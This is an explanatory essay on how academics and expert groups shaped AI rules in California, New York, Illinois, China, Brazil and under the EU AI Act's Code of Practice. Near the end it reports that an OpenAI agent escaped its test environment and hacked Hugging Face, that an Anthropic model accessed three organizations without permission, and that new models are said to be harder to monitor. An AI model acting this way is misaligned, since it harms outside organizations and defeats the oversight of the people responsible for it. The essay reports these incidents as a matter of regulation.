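On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required AI developers to take measures against catastrophic harm. Exactly one year later, he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish the measures they take. Between the veto and the signing, a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice published a report. Because legislators openly credited it, few proposals in American AI law have better evidence of influence. But most of SB 53's main provisions were already in SB 1047, so the report probably did more to get them passed than to shape them.

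### SB 1047 and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks; Encode Justice, which began as a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. According to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the first version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and certify that the models lacked hazardous capabilities.

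The version that the legislature passed that August applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down;
- assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor to check that they complied.

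A new state Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope and set standards for audits. If a model caused a death or property damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

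Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill. Opponents included OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill didn't account for how people used a model. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He asked three academics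 to provide this analysis.

### The working group's report

The three were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft on March 18, 2025. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who have both argued for strict rules on advanced AI, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many claims about catastrophic risk. The group then received more than 60 public comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society.

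The draft had broad appeal. CalMatters quoted praise from Wiener, a safety advocate and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that later opposed SB 53. Most critics thought the draft was too vague. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired a group campaigning on technology and democracy, said it mainly urged California to wait and see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals.

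The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on June 17 and took no position on any bill. It starts from a problem that an international panel led by Bengio had called the "evidence dilemma". If officials act on weak evidence, their rules may be useless, and if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The report recommends beginning with rules that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. It cites tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the harm from their products than they told the public. Under its "trust but verify" approach, regulators should draw on developers' expertise, but outsiders should be able to check developers' claims.

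### From recommendations to clauses

In early 2025 SB 53 was a modest bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. After the final report appeared, Wiener's office changed the bill to "more closely align" with the recommendations, as Lima-Strong reported. The July version added a requirement to publish safety protocols, a report for each new model and a system for reporting incidents. The additions reduced its support somewhat. The state Senate had passed the modest version 37 to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 8 on the final one.

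The best account of the changes comes from two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025). The first, prepared for a hearing on July 16, set passages from the report beside the clauses they supported. The second, published in September, repeated that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations." Legislative staff rarely identify a source so directly. The findings at the start of the July bill also name the working group and repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word. This makes the evidence grade 1, although findings, like recitals in EU law, impose no duties.

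| Subject | What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Public information about risks, safeguards and how the two relate | Large developers publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, for a narrow set of harms at first | Developers report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
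| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report risks in good faith, even if nobody has broken a law | Protection for employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 |
| Independent assessment | Outside evaluation of models, with legal protection for the evaluators | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators, if at all |
| Scope | Do not rely on training compute alone; avoid general tests of company size; make thresholds easy to change | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue; only the legislature can change this |

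The bill matches the report most closely in its incident system, which copies the report's combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting. The report also gives three practical tests for a good threshold: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. In a smaller but more distinctive match, the July bill required the Attorney General to consider nearly the same three points when updating the definition of a large developer.

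The committee sometimes cited the report in support of measures that the report had not quite recommended. In July it quoted the report's caveats about relying on compute, then added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. It credited that figure to a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against tests of company size because a small company can build a dangerous model. Trade associations seeking changes to the bill quoted this passage to the legislature.

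The committee treated audits similarly, adding a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The report praised third-party auditing, but it described at length a different kind of review, in which outside researchers test the models themselves. It valued these researchers' lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers," an independence that an auditor paid by the developer does not have.

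### What the last amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill again on September 5, a week before the final votes. The committee listed more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill and said they were made "to address opposition concerns." It did not say who had asked for which change, but it had printed long letters from opponents, including one from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. Readers can compare the requests in these letters with the amended bill.

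| July version | Final version | What opponents had asked for in the printed letters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits | Nothing about audits; the committee added them after receiving the July letters |
| The Attorney General can change which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology advises the legislature | The trade groups objected to giving the Attorney General this power |
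| Penalties of up to $10 million | Penalties of up to $1 million | Lighter enforcement and 60 days to correct violations, but no particular maximum |
| Whistleblower protection covers contractors | It covers only employees | The trade groups did not want the law to define contractors as employees |
| Revenue threshold of $100 million | $500 million | The trade groups opposed any test based on a developer's size |
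| Developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use | They send the state confidential summaries | The trade groups warned that detailed disclosures would help attackers |

The strongest evidence that the trade groups influenced the law is the amendment on the Attorney General's power. They had argued that the legislature should keep control of the law's scope, and the amendment left that control with the legislature. The legislature gave them more than they requested on contractors. Their letter had suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have protected contractors without calling them employees, but the final law leaves contractors out, including outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities.

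The source of the other changes is less clear. Several people who commented on the draft report had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, but the report does not name them. The governor's staff may also have asked for some of the cuts, and because Newsom had already vetoed one bill, they would not have needed to ask in writing. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

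The lower maximum penalty did not help companies in every case. In the July version, penalties started at $10,000 for a harmless, unknowing violation, with 30 days to correct a first one, and could reach $10 million only for a repeated, knowing violation that endangered people. The final law bases penalties on severity but sets a single maximum of $1 million. In September, the trade groups were still complaining that a company might have to pay that much for a paperwork error.

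A less noticed amendment may matter more to safety researchers. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, by which point the thief has already used the model and the state has lost the chance to prepare.

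### How a voluntary policy became a legal duty

The idea behind the frontier AI framework, SB 53's central requirement, came from AI evaluators. In September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR), which tested models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state in advance which abilities its safeguards could handle. If a model exceeded those limits, the developer would stop training or releasing more powerful models until the safeguards improved.

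Anthropic published the first such policy the same month and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

By 2025, a legislator could therefore present the duty as something companies had already accepted. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The July bill's findings also mentioned them. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The company warned that, without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety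 programs.

METR's idea went from a proposal to a statute, SB 53, in two years, through the companies that the statute regulates. This path is well documented, since Anthropic credited the evaluators and California's legislators credited the companies' commitments, but no official is known to have credited METR for SB 53.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards, but it omits the most demanding part of the original idea, a requirement to stop if the safeguards fall short. The developer must follow its own framework, so a promise to pause would be enforceable while it remained there. The developer can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to break its word quietly, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

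### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. Like SB 53, it required safety protocols and incident reports, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same penalties for a model that cost $100 million to train, which suggests that the drafters had the vetoed bill in mind, though such round numbers could also match by chance.

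California and New York influenced each other's bills. In July the California committee cited audits in the New York bill as a reason to add them to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended law is more like California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Both figures match SB 53. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

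Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years before those California dropped would have started. The California report may have helped by giving legislators a respectable source to cite in favor of outside checks, but the idea predates it. SB 1047 had included audits in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were already considering them.

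Newsom had hoped for this kind of imitation. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a model for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Whether the three laws last depends partly on Congress, which could preempt them.

### Did the report change the law or the politics?

In his veto message, Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same limit, and it places its heaviest duties on the richest companies. If that objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

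The new bill also no longer told developers what they must do to make a model safe, and it had the support of experts the governor had chosen himself. Newsom's group gave him the political cover that Weiss saw commissions provide, so he could sign a safety bill without appearing to reverse himself. The group's report also changed how opponents argued. Trade groups asked Wiener to bring SB 53 closer to the report, which made it difficult for them to claim that California needed no law.

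The bill's origins also suggest that the report's effect was mostly political. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, a safety group founded after the veto. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. That bill already contained safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections, audits and CalCompute, so the sponsors did not need the report to think of them.

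The best argument that the report did influence SB 53 is the timing. Before June 2025 the bill did not require safety frameworks or incident reports, and a few weeks after the final report it required both. Wiener might have been planning to restore them anyway, but he had said in March that his office was considering which of the draft report's recommendations to include. The report also seems to have influenced which parts of SB 1047 came back. It argued at length for disclosure but barely for banning the release of dangerous models, and SB 53 brought back disclosure requirements without the ban.

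The report's own influence can be judged more fairly by its recommendations that had not been in SB 1047. The public's right to report incidents became law, but most of the others did not. The report called for developers to reveal more about where they get their training data and how people use their models, and SB 53 requires neither. It also supported a safe harbor, a legal protection for independent researchers who test models for flaws, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in a 2024 open letter. The sponsors' letter to the committee listed four of the report's recommendations that the bill would carry out, but not the safe harbor, which never appeared in the bill.

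## How do scholars shape AI rules in China, Brazil and other countries?

Chinese scholars advise the officials who write AI rules and sometimes draft passages themselves, but mostly in private. In Brazil, a commission of jurists wrote and published a complete AI bill, so academic authorship is easier to prove there than in China. China has had binding rules on algorithms since 2022, but Brazil has no AI law yet, and its bill is still waiting for a vote in the lower house.

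### The policy funnel

Many foreign observers assume that Xi Jinping dictates China's AI rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found little sign of this. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from a finished regulation and splits it into its terms and requirements. He then looks for the origin of each one in state media, academic work and company reports, and talks to people who took part. He calls the resulting model a "policy funnel" with four layers:

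1. Events in the real world, such as a new technology or business model, create a problem and limit what officials can do about it.
2. Xi's priorities and Communist Party ideology determine how officials understand the problem and which answers are out of the question.
3. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over solutions.
4. Party and state bureaucracies turn some of these solutions into rules. For AI, the leading body has been the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is to control online content.

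Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Scholars have the most room to shape rules in the third layer, partly because AI is new and technical and ministries do not yet have fixed interests in it.

### Recommendation algorithms, layer by layer

China's first major binding regulation on algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, covers the software that decides what people see in news, video and shopping apps. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) links the regulation's origins to Toutiao, an app that chose news stories by algorithm and was China's most popular news app by 2016. In December 2016, Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values.

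This directly challenged the party, which since 1949 had largely decided which news got prominence. The *People's Daily*, its main newspaper, answered that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the paper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Scholars had no visible part in these events.

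Chinese scholars contributed to early work on rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China had an industry alliance study both technologies. A government think tank led the work with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The group drafted technical requirements and a pledge for companies, which gave an early idea of what the rules might contain.

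The clearest academic contribution came from labor sociology. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zheng Guanghai of Central China Normal University had spent years surveying food delivery workers, whose routes, deadlines and pay depended on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long article about riders who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to deliver on time. The article went viral. The following July the State Council, China's cabinet, told delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. In August the CAC published a draft regulation that required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. This requirement became Article 20 of the final text.

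Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the public anger led to the clause. That is close to grade 2 evidence, but the advisers are anonymous and credited the magazine, so the sociologists' influence is less direct. Their research reached officials through the mass media, one of the channels Weiss described in the United States. The state was much less willing to listen to the workers themselves. Police detained leaders of delivery strikes and, in early 2021, arrested a prominent labor organizer.

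The regulation also created a registry in which companies must describe any algorithm that can sway public opinion. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, had called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies. But the Chinese government already kept registers of websites and blockchain services, so officials could have had the idea without either expert. The evidence for each expert's influence is grade 4. The registry later became a powerful tool when officials began withholding registration from generative AI models until they were satisfied that the models were safe.

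At the fourth layer, the CAC relies heavily on outsiders because it has limited technical and legal expertise in AI. It may consult more than 100 experts on one regulation. Most comment, but the agency asks some to write passages, occasionally as part of a formal "expert drafting small group". The draft then goes to the agency's other bureaus, to other ministries and to the public, and the ministries see it once more before it is final. China's antitrust regulator probably used this process to add a ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms. The ban was not in the public draft, and the regulator co-signed the final version.

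Companies use the third layer too. By early 2020 officials were planning rules on deepfakes. In a report that May, the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the new term, yet the CAC put it in the title of its next AI regulation, published in draft in January 2022. Because the term was rare, this is a strong grade 3 match, though Sheehan could not find out how it entered the draft. The report may also have backfired, because it applied the term to many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and the regulation covers them as well.

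The funnel describes these two cases well but is hard to test. Like Kingdon's three streams, it fits almost any history, especially since proposals can pass through the layers in any order. Sheehan also chose regulations that had passed, so his method cannot show how often officials ignored scholars' proposals. Both regulations came from the CAC, whereas a national AI law would have to go through the State Council and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where a scholar's contacts at the CAC might matter less.

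### The scholars' draft laws

China had no general AI law as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, and scholars soon began publishing their own. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law that August, and DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) collected comments on it from six specialists. The team proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky products and services that would require a license to develop or provide.

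In March 2024 a group around Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law proposed a draft with a different structure, which placed extra duties on "critical AI". This category included systems used in critical infrastructure and foundation models above a certain size. The size threshold resembles the compute thresholds of the EU and the United States, except that the scholars left the number for the government to set.

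Zhejiang University published a third draft in October 2026. Caixin reported that it was meant to protect users while sparing companies duplicate paperwork and some advance approvals. A second version followed on November 7, with rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to a news report translated by Cowhig (2026), users would have to be able to set an agent's purpose, powers and time limit, and the agent could not widen its own powers by reinterpreting the task or calling on other tools. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gave the example that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants could not go on to order a meal or pay for it.

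None of these drafts has official status. The government has not published a draft of its own, so outsiders cannot check what it has borrowed from them.

Scholars also disagree about how soon China should pass a general AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng works at the same academy as the team behind the 2023 model law. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi argued that China should first make separate rules for particular uses, then pass a general law once officials understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well existing rules work. In the English excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi adds that comprehensive laws tend to be too general. Zhi would eventually move the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation, which would give them more authority.

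So far the government has done roughly what Zhi recommends. This is poor evidence that Zhi persuaded it, because a scholar at a state academy speaking to an official newspaper may simply be explaining existing policy.

The official timetable has changed several times. The State Council repeated its promise of a draft law in 2024 but left the law out of its plan for 2025. Its plan for 2026 calls for faster work on "comprehensive AI legislation", according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature's Standing Committee published a more cautious plan the same day. In it, the committee told the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation, which it would review if circumstances allowed.

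On November 3 an official at China's national planning agency again promised to speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session at which it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. It also adopted laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica, but none on AI (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Cowhig expects the legislature to discuss a draft in 2027 but cites no official timetable.

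### Frontier risks in official Chinese documents

The idea that people must stay in control of AI entered official Chinese guidance before ChatGPT. In 2019, an expert committee connected to the science ministry and chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University published eight governance principles, including one that AI should be safe and controllable. In its 2021 ethical norms, the committee said that humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. But Xi Jinping had already said in a 2018 speech that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", so the committee may have been elaborating on his words.

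More specific warnings followed. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognized that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety. Two months later a national standards committee published a governance framework warning that future systems might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from humans.

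Several prominent scientists had been making the same argument. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, co-wrote a 2024 article on extreme AI risks with Xue, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin and others. In 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke to the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction. These scientists have access to officials and raised the issue before the 2024 documents appeared, but no official is known to have credited them, so the evidence is grade 4.

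Influence is even harder to trace in Chinese because, as Sheehan points out, the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official sentence about AI *anquan* can refer to losing control of a model, to hackers or to politically unacceptable content, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether the safety researchers had any influence. The 2024 framework is unusual because it explicitly describes loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

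### Brazil's commission of jurists

In 2021 Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a short AI bill that consisted mostly of principles. The Senate wanted something more substantial, so in 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who specializes in data protection, was the rapporteur, the member in charge of the report. Other members included Bruno Bioni and Danilo Doneda, who were also data protection scholars.

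The commission held public hearings and in December 2022 delivered a report of more than 900 pages with a complete draft law. Pacheco introduced the draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338. The bill's official justification names the commission, which is grade 1 evidence that the commission influenced the bill, though the bill is not yet law.

The jurists' draft followed the European Commission's 2021 proposal in banning uses with "excessive risk" and imposing special duties on high-risk systems. The jurists also added a chapter of rights, which the EU proposal lacked, for people affected by AI systems. These included rights to an explanation, to challenge a decision and to have a human review it. This emphasis is not surprising, since the commission had so many data protection specialists. Pacheco probably settled much of the bill's character when he chose the members.

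A Senate committee then rewrote the draft, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. The Senate kept the risk categories, the impact assessments for high-risk systems and the chapter on rights, but it made the rights to an explanation and to a challenge apply only to high-risk systems. It also removed the jurists' rule that providers and operators of these systems are liable for harm even if they are not at fault, leaving liability to existing civil and consumer law.

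The biggest addition in the later text was a requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders. The jurists had proposed letting research institutions, journalists, museums and libraries analyze protected works by computer. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described the payment requirement as a proposal in November 2026.

The bill has been with the Chamber of Deputies since the Senate vote. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote until the two houses could agree, and said deputies were still working on the text. The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, almost four years after the jurists finished their work. If the Chamber amends it, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes.

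### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, worked with researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London on a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They did this work while governments were negotiating the Council's convention on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires countries that join to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to all three. The governments left the method out of the treaty but adopted it that November as optional guidance.

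### What outsiders can check

Chinese scholars may well have more influence over binding rules than Brazilian ones, but their influence is much harder to demonstrate. Outsiders can compare the CAC's public draft of a regulation with the final version, but they cannot read the earlier drafts or the ministries' comments, and they often do not know which experts took part. The legislature is not much more open. Its delegates have proposed AI laws, but Changhao found no meaningful update on them in the committees' reports for 2025 (*Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

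Because of this secrecy, others may overestimate the Chinese scholars who advertise their work as advisers and overlook a scholar who wrote an entire article of a regulation but cannot say so. Sheehan's interviews are the best evidence available, but nobody else can check them. Most claims about an individual Chinese scholar will therefore stay at grade 3 or 4, even when they are true.

Brazil's jurists undisputedly wrote the first text, but they could easily be given too much credit, because the duties companies will eventually have depend on a negotiation between the two houses that is much harder to follow. The EU's expert group on AI is an intermediate case, since it published its drafts and its members' names, but Commission officials wrote the actual proposal in private. The evidence is far better for Brazil's jurists than for China's labor sociologists, although of the two groups only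 the sociologists can point to a clause that companies already have to obey.

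## Who writes the technical detail after a law has passed?

Independent experts wrote much of the practical detail behind the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. This detail is in the Code of Practice, a July 2025 document that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission now asks developers about outside testing of their models, which the Code requires and the Act does not. Volunteers on standards committees write similar detail for high-risk systems, and their delays helped persuade legislators to postpone the rules for those systems.

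### What counts as a "model evaluation"?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" with methods that reflect the state of the art. It does not specify which dangers to test for, how hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability, or who should do the testing. This vague wording is useful because testing methods change within months, while amending an EU law takes years. General duties also let companies find cheaper ways to comply and let regulators respond to problems that nobody foresaw.

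The Code lists the main risks to test for and tells developers to bring in independent evaluators, and Commission documents add further detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, held a workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to be an evaluator. It published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Another commitment in the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment at length and adds a checklist.

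The lower layers have less legal force but contain more practical instructions. Companies that sign the Code can use it as evidence of compliance, though not as conclusive proof. Those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying and can expect more questions.

### Writing the Code

The idea of a code came from the informal paper in which France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" instead of binding rules. Negotiators kept the binding rules and added codes of practice to help explain them.

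Under the EU's data protection and online platform laws, the companies covered usually write such codes. For this one, the AI Office instead appointed 13 unpaid, independent chairs and vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report behind California's SB 53. Most of the 13 worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montreal.

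The AI Office received 427 responses to its first consultation on the code of practice, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on September 30, 2024. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Participants could comment in writing on every draft, but only a few could speak at the four plenary meetings. The chairs held separate workshops with developers, though they were free to meet anyone else who asked.

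The chairs did not need the participants' agreement, so they could keep a measure that most participants disliked. The 2019 expert group, by contrast, had reduced long-term risks to a footnote to reach consensus. Loss of control is now one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The chairs were still constrained, because the Code would have achieved little if the major developers had refused to sign it, and because it needed a positive assessment from the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states.

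### What changed between the drafts

The list of systemic risks changed in every draft. The first draft listed six, including large-scale discrimination. The second separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights and public security. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that critics objected to making problems like discrimination optional. The third draft weakened the optional category further by renaming it "other types of risks for potential consideration".

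The final Code removed the two-tier list. Torchio and Goodger welcome this and write that the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, but an appendix still singles out four that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, including threats to fundamental rights, developers must follow a set process to decide whether they are systemic. Discrimination used to be a named risk, and now a company may or may not identify it as one.

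External evaluation fared better. The third draft required independent assessment before release, and the final version kept this requirement with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the assessment if its model is at least as safe as one that already complies, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models. But the last round of drafting removed a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers.

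Companies, especially foreign ones, opposed strict measures on risk and copyright and repeatedly said they might not sign. Representatives of the US administration also tried to influence the text. Torchio and Goodger add that experts in the working groups found the Commission much less open from about the time of the third draft. The whistleblower commitment disappeared during those months, but the only evidence that companies or the US administration caused this is the timing, which is grade 4 evidence.

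There is also a legal explanation for the treatment of discrimination, since the Act's definition of systemic risk may exclude problems that smaller models share. Outsiders may not learn which explanation is right for some time, because the chairs signed an agreement to keep the drafting confidential until July 2030 unless the AI Office lets them speak.

### Signatures and the first enforcement

Twenty-six companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two former opponents of binding rules, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

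The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models in their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked the most advanced developers how they protect models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than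 30 companies about copyright.

The regulator's question about evaluators is the best evidence that researchers can add something at this stage that they could not get into the law. After negotiators dropped Parliament's requirement for independent experts, the chairs put outside evaluation into the Code, and a year later the regulator was asking companies about it. Outside evaluation is still not a binding rule, so a developer could argue that it evaluated its models adequately without outsiders, and a court might agree.

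In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organizations without permission. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November it asked for more, including information about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

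Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Some argue that its research exemption covers models that are still being tested. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. A year earlier, Torchio and Goodger had warned of a similar weakness in the Code. Signatories must give the AI Office a full report on a model only when they release it, so officials could learn about a new danger too late.

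The actions made public so far are mostly requests for information. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable legal powers, had about 250 employees in 2025. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others ask EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check what developers say about their own models.

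### The Scientific Panel and the commissioned studies

The Commission appointed the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, in June 2026. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Members serve in a personal capacity and advise the AI Office on general-purpose models.

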